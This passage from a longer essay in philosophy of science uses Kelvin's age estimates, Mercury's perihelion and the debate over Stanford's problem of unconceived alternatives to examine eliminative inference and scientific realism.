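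Meteors were a better candidate, because a body falling into the Sun arrives at enormous speed and gives up its energy as heat. But to keep the Sun shining, meteors totaling one forty-seventh of the Earth's mass would have to fall in every year. If they came from beyond the Earth's orbit, the Sun's growing mass would have noticeably shortened our year. If they came from nearer the Sun, they should have disturbed Mercury. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had recently found an unexplained motion in Mercury's orbit, and Kelvin took it as evidence of small bodies circling close to the Sun. But the effect was much too small for the amount of matter the theory required.

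Kelvin concluded that the Sun was giving off heat left over from its formation. When small bodies fall together under gravity and make a sphere of uniform density, they release energy equal to

3GM² ÷ 5R

where M is the sphere's mass, R is its radius, and G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. Kelvin found that this was 20 million times the Sun's annual output, and modern values for the Sun give about 19 million. Some of the energy might have escaped during formation, which would lower the figure, and the Sun's dense centre would raise it. He took 10 million years' supply as his lowest estimate and thought 100 million possible. The Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, he wrote, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

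Kelvin argued that "no other natural explanation, except by chemical action, can be conceived." Since chemical action was inadequate, he concluded that the heat had to come from gravity. This is an eliminative inference, and the quoted sentence is its riskiest premise. Kelvin also pointed out that meteors were the only candidate known to exist from independent evidence. Darwin's critics demanded much the same kind of evidence for gemmules. Enough meteors could have produced the heat, but to show that they had, Kelvin still had to rule out every other explanation.

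The gap in Kelvin's list of energy sources affected only his upper limit. He knew of one source large enough to show that the Sun could have shone for 10 million years, but to rule out 500 million he needed to know that there were no others.

Kelvin did allow for unknown sources of heat, in a proviso at the end of the article. He wrote that the Sun would not keep the Earth habitable for many more millions of years unless "the great storehouse of creation" held sources of heat that nobody yet knew about. The proviso applied to his forecast of the Sun's future. He attached nothing like it to his limit on the Sun's past, and it changed none of his numbers.

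The missing source was nuclear fusion. At the Sun's centre, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium and release enough energy to keep the Sun shining for about ten billion years. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* is surely right that nobody could have produced a correct theory of the Sun before physicists discovered the structure of the atom. But Kelvin could still have doubted that his list was complete, because geologists already had evidence that the Earth was very old. Darwin, for example, had estimated that the sea took 300 million years to wear down the Weald, a region of southern England.

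Kelvin used his result to argue against Darwin's estimate. He asked whether it was more probable that matter in the Sun differs from matter in our laboratories a thousand times more than physics requires, or that a stormy sea wears away chalk a thousand times faster than Darwin supposed. He had good reason to distrust Darwin's figure, a rough guess that Darwin himself had withdrawn. But he offered only these two possibilities and left out the possibility that the Sun had a source of energy nobody knew about.

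The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin did raise that possibility in 1899, suggesting that atoms might contain enormous energies and that the extreme conditions at the centre of the Sun might release some of them. Physicists had discovered radioactivity three years before but had not yet measured the heat it gives off. Chamberlin could not say how the release would work or how much energy to expect, so he had identified where a theory might be missing but had no rival to Kelvin's to propose.

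### The Earth's heat

Kelvin's other calculation concerned the Earth. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth, by roughly 1°F for every 50 feet, so heat must be flowing out of the ground. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, Kelvin (1863) considered several explanations for this heat. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that underground chemical reactions produce heat, which drives electric currents that separate the chemicals again, in an endless cycle. Kelvin compared this to a self-winding clock that runs for ever. He thought a slow combustion creeping inwards everywhere was extremely improbable, though not absolutely impossible.

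The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had proposed that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin calculated that if this had happened more than 20,000 years ago, the region must have been over 100°F warmer than the Earth's surface is now to leave so much heat in the ground. Such heat would have killed all plants and animals. A more recent passage would not have needed to be so hot, but people would have recorded it. The remaining explanation was that the Earth had begun as molten rock, turned solid, and been cooling ever since.

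In a cooling solid, the outer layer loses its heat first, and the layer thickens as time passes. The temperature then rises less steeply with depth. This makes the steepness a kind of clock:

age = (initial temperature)² ÷ (π × diffusivity × gradient²)

The gradient is the rise in temperature with depth, and the diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin got 98 million years with an initial temperature of 7,000°F and 200 million with 10,000°F, since the age depends on the square of the temperature. Because he knew so little about how rock behaves when very hot, he gave a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

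The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than eleven times Kelvin's upper limit. His range covered uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not about whether the formula described the Earth. Better measurements made the estimate less accurate. By the 1890s, experiments had shown that rock melts at a much lower temperature than Kelvin had assumed, and the American geologist Clarence King used them to reduce the estimate to 24 million years. Kelvin came to accept nearly the same figure.

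King also noted that astronomers and physicists had arrived at 15 or 20 million years for the Sun's age, and argued that the agreement strengthened the case. Agreement between two independent methods normally does, because they are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. Here the agreement was a coincidence. The calculation for the Sun left out a source of energy, and the calculation for the Earth had a quite different fault.

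### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found that fault in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published his argument in *Nature* the next year. England, Molnar and Richter explain the argument in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (2007). Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as through rock at the surface. If heat moves more easily deep down, the interior can keep supplying heat to the outer layer, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts far longer.

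Writing in American Scientist (2007), the same three geophysicists compare Kelvin's Earth to a hot roast turkey in a freezer, and Perry's to a bottle of hot cider. The turkey's outer meat cools quickly while the heat in the middle takes hours to get out. In the bottle, currents keep bringing hot cider to the glass. For a planet of radius R, with a solid lid of thickness L over a well-stirred interior, the time the interior takes to lose about two-thirds of its heat is

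R × L ÷ (3 × diffusivity)

In Perry's model, a lid 50 kilometres thick gives an age for the Earth of about three billion years. The model fits the measured heat flow at any age up to two or three billion years, so the heat flow constrains the Earth's age very little.

Perry argued that heat might move more easily at depth because hot or dense rock might conduct better and because a partly fluid interior would carry heat by convection. Kelvin's published reply, which Scientific American reprinted as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, dealt with the conduction of heat in rock. The physicist Robert Weber had sent him measurements on five kinds of rock. Basalt and marble conducted about as well hot as cool, while rock salt, anhydrite and quartz conducted considerably worse when hotter. Kelvin also showed that Perry had overestimated the effect, and Perry had by then corrected one of his own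 results from 441 times Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age to 131 times. Kelvin had the stronger argument on these points, but he didn't discuss convection in the reply.

Kelvin thought he had ruled out a fluid interior more than thirty years earlier. He had calculated from the tides that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than glass and probably more rigid than steel, so it could not be a thin crust over liquid. Perry answered that a material can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years. He gave the example of cobbler's wax because Kelvin liked to demonstrate this behaviour with it. Kelvin would float corks on water, cover them with a layer of the wax and put bullets on top, and after a year the bullets had sunk through the wax and the corks had risen. England and colleagues think that Kelvin and nearly everyone else missed Perry's point completely. Geophysicists now believe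 that the Earth's mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, is solid and flows slowly, much as Perry suggested.

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radioactive decay gives off heat, and several physicists concluded that this was what Kelvin had overlooked. Ernest Rutherford liked to recall a lecture he gave in 1904 with the elderly Kelvin in the audience. When he reached the awkward passage about the age of the Earth, it occurred to him to say that Kelvin had set his limit "provided no new source of heat was discovered", and Kelvin beamed at him. Rutherford was giving Kelvin more credit than he was due, because Kelvin's proviso about unknown sources had been about the Sun. His only caveat in the paper on the Earth was that the simple cooling theory was preferable "in the present state of science".

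Radioactivity is also a misleading explanation of Kelvin's error about the Earth's age. Radioactive decay accounts for about half the heat now leaving the Earth, but England and colleagues point out that the radioactive elements are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outer 100 kilometres or so. If Kelvin had included radioactive heat in his calculation and changed nothing else, he would have got almost the same age.

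Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, says that the discovery of radioactivity destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations. This fairly explains why scientists gave up his limit on the Earth's age, especially since radioactive decay also let them date rocks directly. But although radioactivity was a real gap in Kelvin's list of heat sources, scientists were wrong to assume that it explained his mistake about the Earth, which came from how he thought heat moved.

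### Neptune and Vulcan

Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse, and the point where it comes closest to the Sun is called its perihelion. The pull of the other planets makes the perihelion creep round the Sun. ThatsMaths' *Mercury's Mercurial Orbit* (2022) gives the nineteenth-century figures for this movement as 565 arcseconds a century observed and 527 expected, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The excess of 38 arcseconds a century would take over three million years to add up to a full circle, but astronomers had observed Mercury crossing the face of the Sun since the seventeenth century and could time the crossings well enough to detect the excess. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later repeated the analysis with more observations and raised the figure to 43 arcseconds.

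Le Verrier announced the excess in 1859. Thirteen years earlier, he had faced a similar problem with Uranus, which was straying from its predicted path. He assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that spot and found Neptune the same night, less than a degree away.

So Le Verrier tried the same idea again. First he checked whether astronomers had got the mass of Venus wrong. Raising it by about a tenth would explain Mercury's motion, but Venus would then disturb the Earth more than anyone observed. He then proposed "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets", inside Mercury's orbit (quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*).

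A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault soon reported seeing a small dark disc cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and worked out an orbit for the new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier estimated that it was far too small to cause the whole effect. Astronomers watched the Sun on the dates when Vulcan should have crossed it again and saw nothing convincing. Two observers reported new objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but others could not confirm them. In the first decade of the twentieth century, astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun at several eclipses and found no planet that could explain the effect.

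### Dust, a flattened Sun and a new law of gravity

Matter too fine to see as separate bodies was harder to rule out. On a clear evening, a faint glow called the zodiacal light extends up from the horizon after sunset, which shows that something near the Sun scatters light. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger worked out a distribution of dust that would account for Mercury's motion and for a smaller discrepancy in the orbit of Venus. Several astronomers thought this was the best explanation available. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys later showed that so much dust would shine far more brightly than the zodiacal light does.

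A flattened Sun was another possibility. If the Sun bulged at its equator, its gravity would differ slightly from that of a perfect sphere, and Mercury's perihelion would advance. A bulge large enough to cause the whole effect should have been measurable, but astronomers who measured the Sun's diameter in different directions did not find one. Such a bulge would also have tilted Mercury's orbit in a way that nobody observed.

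Newton's law itself might be wrong. Under the law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that the exponent might be slightly larger than 2. Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, started from the figures of Le Verrier and Newcomb. If the exponent is 2 + d, where d is very small, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances on each revolution by

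180° × d

Mercury completes about 415 revolutions in a century. To get 43 arcseconds, d must be 0.00000016, so the exponent becomes 2.00000016.

Newcomb adopted the idea provisionally. It was simple, and it could be tested, because the same exponent should affect every orbit. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times in a century, so under Hall's law the closest point of its orbit should advance by nearly 140 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. By 1903, within ten years of Hall's proposal, the mathematician Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to rule out such a large extra advance, which gave astronomers good reason to drop Hall's law.

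### Einstein's explanation

Einstein had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, when he began to work on a new theory of gravity. *Mercury's perihelion* (2021), which includes an annotated translation of his 1915 paper on the subject, reports that an early version, the *Entwurf* (draft) theory, gave only 18 arcseconds. This poor result did not make him abandon it. On 18 November 1915, using nearly final equations, he got 43 arcseconds. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* notes that the derivation carried over unchanged to the finished theory.

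In general relativity the perihelion advances on each revolution, in radians, by

6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

Here M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives about a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution, or 43 arcseconds a century. Hall's law gives the same total, but Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury. Einstein's formula left him nothing to adjust, since astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in it. The formula also gives a much smaller effect for planets farther out, where astronomers had found little discrepancy.

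Einstein wrote in *Relativity*, his book for general readers, that classical mechanics could explain the effect only with improbable hypotheses devised for the purpose. That is an accurate description of Hall's exponent but a less accurate one of the dust hypothesis, which had independent support from the zodiacal light and failed because there was too little dust.

### Which assumption is at fault

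To predict Mercury's motion, an astronomer needs the law of gravity, a list of the bodies that pull on Mercury, their masses, and a long calculation. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure does not show which. Duhem made this point too. Philosophers call everything the prediction depends on, except the theory under test, an auxiliary assumption.

Before Galle found Neptune, George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had wondered whether the inverse-square law might fail at the distance of Uranus, but the cause was an undiscovered planet. Mercury's orbit did require a new theory of gravity. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes Le Verrier as applying the assumption that had worked for Neptune, and he could not have known from the 38-arcsecond discrepancy alone that it would fail this time. Smith's *Closing the Loop* observes that by 1887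 no scientific theory had undergone more extensive or stringent testing than Newton's theory of gravity. This testing made it reasonable to suspect an unseen planet before suspecting Newton's theory, but it did not supply the missing theory.

Even Hall, who correctly suspected the law of gravity, replaced it with another wrong law. At the time, someone who had ruled out a planet, dust, a bulging Sun and a changed exponent in that law could have said only that the cause was something else.

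Kelvin and the geologists were in the same position. The physical calculations made the Earth too young to account for what geologists saw in the rocks, so something was wrong. It could have been the geologists' estimates of erosion, the list of energy sources, or the assumption that the Earth cools like a solid ball. The Sun's age was wrong because the list was incomplete, but the Earth's was wrong mainly because of the assumption about cooling. Physicists who had just learned of a new source of heat naturally blamed the list for both errors.

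### Missing, ignored and rejected explanations

These episodes contain failures of several kinds, and they do not all support the problem of unconceived alternatives. Nobody had formulated nuclear fusion in 1862 or general relativity in 1859, and Stanford's new induction needs cases like these. Perry had formulated slow convection in the Earth and explained it in a leading journal, but few people took it up. Scientists there failed to weigh an idea they already had, and more imagination would not have helped. Astronomers formulated Hall's law and the flattened Sun, tested them, and rejected them on good evidence, as eliminative inference requires.

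General relativity supports Stanford's argument better than fusion does. Fusion requires ideas about atoms that had no support in 1862, so it is hard to argue that the evidence of the time favoured it as much as gravitational contraction, although the evidence did allow for some unknown source of heat. General relativity also used ideas that were foreign to physicists in 1859. But it agrees very closely with Newton's theory about the other planets and also explains Mercury's orbit, so the observations Le Verrier already had supported it somewhat better than the theory he accepted. This partly answers Magnus's example of special relativity in 1785, when no observation gave anyone a reason to consider it. Le Verrier had such an observation but no way to get from it to Einstein's theory.

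Whether an idea counts as rejected, ignored or unconceived can depend on how we describe it. Kelvin rejected a liquid interior on good evidence, since a liquid Earth would bulge with the tides. He also had good evidence for rejecting Perry's suggestion about hot rock, but he never answered the claim that a solid interior could flow slowly. A historian who recorded all of this as "a fluid Earth" could classify it as rejected or as ignored, and one who had not heard of Perry would probably call it unconceived.

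Scientists can also reopen a rejected explanation. In 1967 the American physicists Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun was slightly flattened after all. The flattening they measured would account for about 3 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds a century. General relativity already accounted for all 43, so the two effects together would have been too large. Dicke had a rival theory of gravity that could be adjusted to give the remaining 40 or so. Later measurements found a much rounder Sun, whose shape contributes well under a tenth of an arcsecond a century.

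## How far the cases generalise: samples, growth and the organisation of science

To support the new induction, Stanford's book lists seven lines of theories besides heredity in which he thinks scientists made the same mistake. They include theories of disease, which went from unbalanced humours to foul air to germs, and theories of light, which went from particles to waves to quantum mechanics. He admits the list is short, but says it is enough to show that the pattern is characteristic of theoretical science in many fields and periods.

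In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi objects that a list like this is not a fair sample. A few smokers who never get lung cancer do not refute the link between smoking and cancer, because they may be exceptions. Similarly, we can learn little about most theories from a few that had unconceived rivals, unless every theory had the same chance of being on the list. The selection could be biased even if nobody intended it to be.

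This criticism is right about the list, but it is less damaging to the detailed study of heredity. Stanford says he looked where he expected missed alternatives to be hardest to find, which makes the ones he found better evidence. According to Ruhmkorff, Stanford thought biology less prone to them than theoretical physics, and he chose a period recent enough for its biologists to share basic assumptions with today's.

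### Random samples

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tries to do better by drawing examples at random from reference books. His first attempt, in 2013, used 40 theories and 40 laws, and found that scientists still accept many more of them than they have discarded. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called that work preliminary. For the later study, Mizrahi searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". (A posit is something that a theory says exists.) He got 1,046 entries, picked 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them by their standing today:

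| Standing today | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | 80% | electrons, enzymes, isotopes, ionisation energy |
| Abandoned | 3 | 7.5% | the ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | 12.5% | superstrings, the multiverse, jumping genes |

A sample of forty is small but large enough for his purpose. If he drew it fairly, the true share of accepted entries is probably between 65% and 90%, so it is unlikely that most entries have been abandoned. The doubts are about the source he sampled and what he counted.

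A physics dictionary published in 2015 mainly explains terms that physicists use now. Mizrahi points out that his sources do have entries on caloric and phlogiston, and that the companion goes back to the Renaissance. Even so, a sample drawn from modern dictionaries is likely to undercount discarded theories, much as a sample from this year's telephone directory would undercount failed businesses.

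Many of the entries are also not theories that scientists accepted over rivals. Ionisation energy, for example, is a quantity that chemists measure. Five of the 32 accepted entries are kinds or arrangements of ions, so chemists would lose all five if they gave up ions. The entries "mesomerism" and "resonance" are two names for the same idea in chemistry.

Mizrahi's sorting is also open to dispute. He puts jumping genes among the debated posits, although biologists accept that some stretches of DNA move around the genome, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He counts epigenesis as abandoned, but Stanford lists it as the successor to the theory that an embryo starts with its parts already formed. Reclassifying both would help Mizrahi's argument. But epigenesis can mean that an embryo's parts form gradually, which is true, or that a vital force forms them,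 which biologists no longer believe. Whether a posit counts as having survived can therefore depend on how much we include in its description.

Mizrahi also searched journal articles and found 32 current posits in 50 results from the life sciences and 42 in 50 from physics. He compares these with the 12 discarded theories on Laudan's list, but the comparison is worth little because the articles all date from 1982 or later and Laudan's list was a set of examples, not a complete count. Mizrahi's current posits from physics include the multiverse, which he had classed as debated.

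### What a count of abandoned theories can measure

Scientists had often thought of the theory that later replaced theirs and wrongly rejected it, so even a perfect count of abandoned theories would not be a count of unconceived alternatives. Frost-Arnold gives several examples. Ptolemy considered the idea that the Earth rotates and argued against it. Eighteenth-century chemists who took heat to be a substance knew of the older view that it is the motion of particles, and argued against it partly because heat can cross a vacuum, where there are no particles to move. Daniel Bernoulli proposed something very like the modern theory of gases in 1738, a century before physicists widely accepted it.

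A count can also err in the other direction, by overstating success. A theory counts as a success if scientists still accept it, even if it has a rival that nobody has thought of. A count made in 1850 would have included Newton's theory of gravity among the successes, though general relativity later replaced it.

The total number of discarded theories also doesn't show which fields discarded them. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines 100 scientific fields that each accept one theory now and have each discarded three. Scientists have then discarded 300 of the 400 theories they ever accepted, and further changes look likely in every field. But the total would be the same if ten fields had changed their theories thirty times each and the other ninety had never changed. Marc Lange called overlooking this the turnover fallacy, and *Global and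 Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* lists it among the objections to the pessimistic induction.

So the counts and the case histories disagree less than they seem to. Mizrahi's figures measure how often scientists give up their posits, while the history of heredity explains why some biologists believed the wrong theory. They conflict only when Stanford says his cases are typical of theoretical science and Mizrahi says that discarded theories are a small minority. A count can supply the total number of theories, which a case history lacks, but it takes a case history to establish whether anyone had thought of the later theory and whether the evidence of the time supported it. To find out how often scientists miss serious rivals, someone would have to draw theories at random from, say, the textbooks of 1880 and write a history of each. Mizrahi started from reference books of the present century,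 so his sample was bound to favour theories that had survived.

### The growth of science

Fahrbach counts scientific work instead of theories, using journal articles as the measure. The number published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for the past three centuries. If it doubles every d years, the share of all articles that appeared in the last t years is

1 − 1 ÷ 2^(t/d)

When scientific output doubles every 20 years, the last 40 years account for three-quarters of everything ever published. Fahrbach also checked published estimates, which put the total number of scientific articles at about 3 million by 1915 and between 60 and 80 million by 2010. He concludes that scientists have done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950.

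Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before Fahrbach wrote, during the first 5% of all scientific work done up to then. The changes in the theory of light were over by the 1930s. Fahrbach says that the most successful theories hardly changed in the 50 to 80 years before he wrote, despite the enormous increase in research. His examples include evolution, the equivalence of mass and energy, and the claim that the brain is a network of neurons. If this is right, the old failures on Laudan's list are a poor guide to whether these theories will last.

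Fahrbach does not claim that everything scientists publish is stable. He cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that reported effective treatments. Later studies, as large or larger and at least as well controlled, contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. He excludes these results because each came from a single study, which is reasonable. But he admits that he has no precise definition of a "most successful" theory, and without one it is easy to exclude whatever fails.

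One item on his list, the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases, is already somewhat doubtful. Biologists long suspected that a slow-acting virus caused scrapie, a fatal disease of sheep. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner argued that the cause was an infectious protein, which he called a prion, and most biologists now agree. Germ theory still accounts for most other infections, but the prion was a basic surprise about what can cause an infection, and it came well after 1950.

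The argument also needs a link between the amount of work and the success of theories. Fahrbach says that more work produces more varied tests, and that passing them makes a theory more successful, but he assumes this link and leaves a full defence of it to future work. The link is partly plausible, because a test can expose a false theory even if nobody has a better one, as when Le Verrier found the excess in Mercury's motion. So research on a large scale gives some protection against rivals that make different predictions about things scientists have already checked, but none against a rival that agrees with the accepted theory on every test so far, which is the kind Stanford has in mind. More articles also do not mean a wider search for rivals. Chemists could publish a thousand papers using the periodic table to design new compounds without anyone looking for an alternative to it.

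If science grows at a steady exponential rate, every generation can also say that most scientific work is recent. With a doubling time of 20 years, the last 50 years always contain about 82% of all scientific work. A physicist in 1900 could have said that four-fifths of scientific work dated from after 1850, and that Newton's theory of gravity had survived it unchanged. Einstein replaced that theory in 1915. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, says the realists' argument tacitly appeals to epistemic privilege, meaning that it treats the present as an unusually good time to judge theories.

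Fahrbach (2016), in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, argues more directly from predictive success, claiming that today's best theories each have far more of it than any refuted theory had. This argument is better because it concerns the evidence for particular theories rather than the number of articles. But a physicist in 1900 could have said much the same of Newton's theory, which had passed more stringent tests than any theory discarded by then. Fahrbach therefore has to show that replacement becomes unlikely at some level of success, and that today's theories have reached that level when Newton's had not.

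### Individuals and communities

In 2008 the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection, that Stanford had shown only what individual scientists missed. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each overlooked an idea that other biologists supplied within a few decades. Godfrey-Smith suggested that eliminative inference depends more than other kinds of reasoning on a reasonably large community with the right incentives. He thought that today's science differs from that of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in its size and in how information flows through it.

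Suppose each scientist in a field has a probability p of thinking of some alternative, and they all think independently. The probability that at least one of n scientists thinks of it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single scientist finds the alternative, is 2%, a community of 100 has an 87% chance of finding it. This calculation assumes that the scientists' chances are independent, but scientists learn from the same textbooks and from each other. If they all share the assumption that hides the alternative, a hundred of them may do little better than one. Darwin and Galton, for example, both assumed that a hereditary particle grows into the part of the body it stands for.

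Stanford answered in his book that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative is evidence that the community had not widely considered it. Mizrahi replies that one person's failure is weak evidence about a community of more than one or two people. He points out that Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865, three years before Darwin published pangenesis, so somebody had already conceived the basic principles of genetics. But Darwin and Galton did not know of Mendel's idea, so they could not weigh it. Mendel's paper is good evidence both that a community can produce an idea its leading members lack and that producing the idea does not ensure they will consider it.

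Better communication would have helped in that case, though it can also do harm. Stanford cites Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of idealised scientific communities. When scientists in these models share more information, they agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a wrong theory, because they drop alternatives too quickly.

### How many rivals are left

Ruhmkorff considers how Stanford could reply to Forber and Godfrey-Smith. He grants, for the sake of argument, that individual scientists are bad at thinking of plausible alternatives. Stanford could still answer that no community will ever find them all because there are too many, as his book suggests when it describes the space of serious alternatives as apparently unbounded. Ruhmkorff objects that this is a claim about how many alternatives exist, and that a record of people failing to notice alternatives does not show that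 there are always more to find.

In a field with only three plausible theories, scientists might think of them one at a time, accepting the first, replacing it with the second, and then replacing that with the third. A historian would find two cases in which scientists accepted a theory because they had not thought of the next one, as Stanford describes, yet no plausible rival would be left. The past failures would even be encouraging, because each ruled out one of the few plausible theories. The historian would find the same record in a field with 300 plausible theories, where the two failures would be a bad sign.

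Ruhmkorff also thinks that Stanford's sample was almost bound to contain only failures, because only discarded theories can enter it. Nobody can point to an unconceived alternative to a present theory without having conceived it, and a realist cannot show that a present theory has none. Ruhmkorff counts Darwin, Galton and Weismann as effectively one case, because by today's standards at most one of their successive answers could be right.

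Stanford might fall back on a weaker argument, that even if scientists eventually find every plausible alternative, they will not know when they have finished, so they should not trust their current theory. Ruhmkorff compares this with refusing to use an investment manager who has run 999 successful portfolios and one failure, because yours might be the next to fail. Whether to trust the manager depends on how often the portfolios fail. Nobody knows the corresponding rate in science, so the argument cannot establish whether scientists should trust their current theory.

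Ruhmkorff concludes that Stanford has not shown that present theories probably have plausible unconceived alternatives. Premise 3 of the earlier argument can therefore be true without step 4 following. But realists have not shown that such alternatives are unlikely either, and Ruhmkorff thinks that full belief in a theory reached by elimination requires some reason to think they are. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) suggests that scientists may acquire evidence of this in the long run.

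The record may be slightly more informative than Ruhmkorff suggests. It becomes harder to believe that a field has only a few good alternatives if scientists keep finding them, and easier if they search hard for decades and find none. Fahrbach's long periods of stability could count as evidence that there are few alternatives. But they would also occur if scientists had stopped looking, or if their institutions made looking unrewarding, which is what Stanford believes has happened.

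### Whether science has become more conservative

Stanford agrees that today's scientific communities are bigger, richer and better connected than those of the past. But he argues that three changes in how science is organised have left them more exposed to unconceived alternatives.

Science became a profession in the middle of the nineteenth century. Before then, most people who studied nature had private means, a patron or some other occupation, and could pursue ideas that their colleagues thought foolish. Patrons sometimes imposed restrictions, but few knew enough to tell a scientist which theory to assume. A professional scientist's income depends on whether other professional scientists think the work is promising.

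After the Second World War, governments began to pay for most academic research through competitive grants, with other scientists judging the proposals. Vannevar Bush, who persuaded the American government to set up what became the National Science Foundation, had wanted to protect "the free play of free intellects". Stanford thinks the system restricted it instead, because applicants propose what they expect a panel to approve. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who won a Nobel Prize for work with bubble chambers, said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch chamber. The third change is the continuing growth of Big Science, research by large organisations with very expensive equipment, which Stanford thinks reduces scientists' freedom further.

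He also cites two experiments on reviewers. In 1977 Michael Mahoney found that referees rated a manuscript's methods, data presentation and contribution more highly when it agreed with their presumed theoretical views. In 2000 Resch and colleagues asked reviewers to assess invented medical studies. The reviewers rated studies supporting conventional treatments more highly than equally strong studies supporting unorthodox ones.

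These experiments are good evidence that reviewers favour familiar conclusions, but weaker evidence about unconceived alternatives, because a reviewer can only reject an idea that somebody has already had. A conservative funding system would mainly lead to ideas being neglected, as Perry's account of heat inside the Earth was. It could still keep theories from being conceived, because turning a rough idea into a theory often takes years of paid work, and people who expect to be refused funding may not start. Stanford's own examples also cause him some difficulty. Freedom from referees may make new theories more likely, but Darwin and Galton had private incomes, could study what they liked, and still missed the alternatives.

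Stanford's claim is about a trend, so a measurement over time would be more useful than anecdotes. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published one in *Nature*, covering about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. They scored each paper from −1 to 1. The score is high if later authors cite the paper without citing the earlier work it built on, and low if they cite both. The average fell in every broad field, which suggested that papers had become less likely to displace earlier work.

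In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of the fall came from faulty records. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the highest score if anyone cites it, and such gaps are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline is real. Whoever is right, the index is only loosely connected to Stanford's question. A paper can score high by describing a popular laboratory technique, without proposing any theory. If it does propose a serious rival, it can still score low when the people who cite it also cite the theory it challenges.

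## What the record implies for theories accepted now

Even if Stanford is right that past scientists in many fields accepted theories because nobody had thought of better ones, realists can still believe much of current science. Most realists today are selective: they believe only the parts of a theory that they expect its replacements to keep.

### Believing part of a theory

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that today's scientists have missed some theories that their successors will adopt. He thinks this does little harm if the missing theories agree with present ones on the claims we have most reason to believe. Realists had already given much the same answer to Laudan's list of discarded theories, so Chakravartty called the new induction a red herring.

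The answer needs a rule for picking out the durable parts in advance, and Chakravartty bases one on detailed causal knowledge. He argues that we should believe in a property if experimenters can manipulate the things that have it in highly systematic ways. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan and Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it has negative charge, and experimenters could use that charge to steer electrons with electric fields. Chakravartty prefers to say that they agreed about the charge rather than about the electron, because people can keep using a word while changing most of what they believe about the thing it names.

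He also thinks that belief should come in degrees. Nobody in the nineteenth century could isolate and manipulate gemmules or germ-plasm, so a careful realist would have had little confidence in Darwin's, Galton's and Weismann's theories of heredity.

Stanford's reply, as Magnus summarises it, is that realists choose the durable parts of old theories in hindsight. We use our own theories to judge both which parts of an old theory made it successful and which parts were true, so the two judgments naturally match. This method would not have helped the scientists who held the old theory, because they needed to know what to believe before the new one arrived.

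In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford adds that realists have proposed many rules for which parts of a theory to believe. Some would believe its equations, others its central causal claims, the properties that instruments detect, or whatever unifies its correct predictions. Later theories sometimes keep the equations and sometimes the entities, and Stanford finds no single kind of content that survives reliably. He also cites studies in which claims that scientists later rejected were essential to a theory's successes.

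Chakravartty discusses the theory of light, which is a good test of both positions. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel calculated how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light is a wave in the ether, an elastic medium filling all of space. When light strikes a transparent surface head-on, the reflected fraction is

((n₁ − n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂))²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each slows light down. For air and ordinary glass, with indices of about 1.0 and 1.5, the formula gives 4%. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave of electric and magnetic fields, and his theory leads to the same formula. Physicists kept the formula when they gave up the ether in the early twentieth century.

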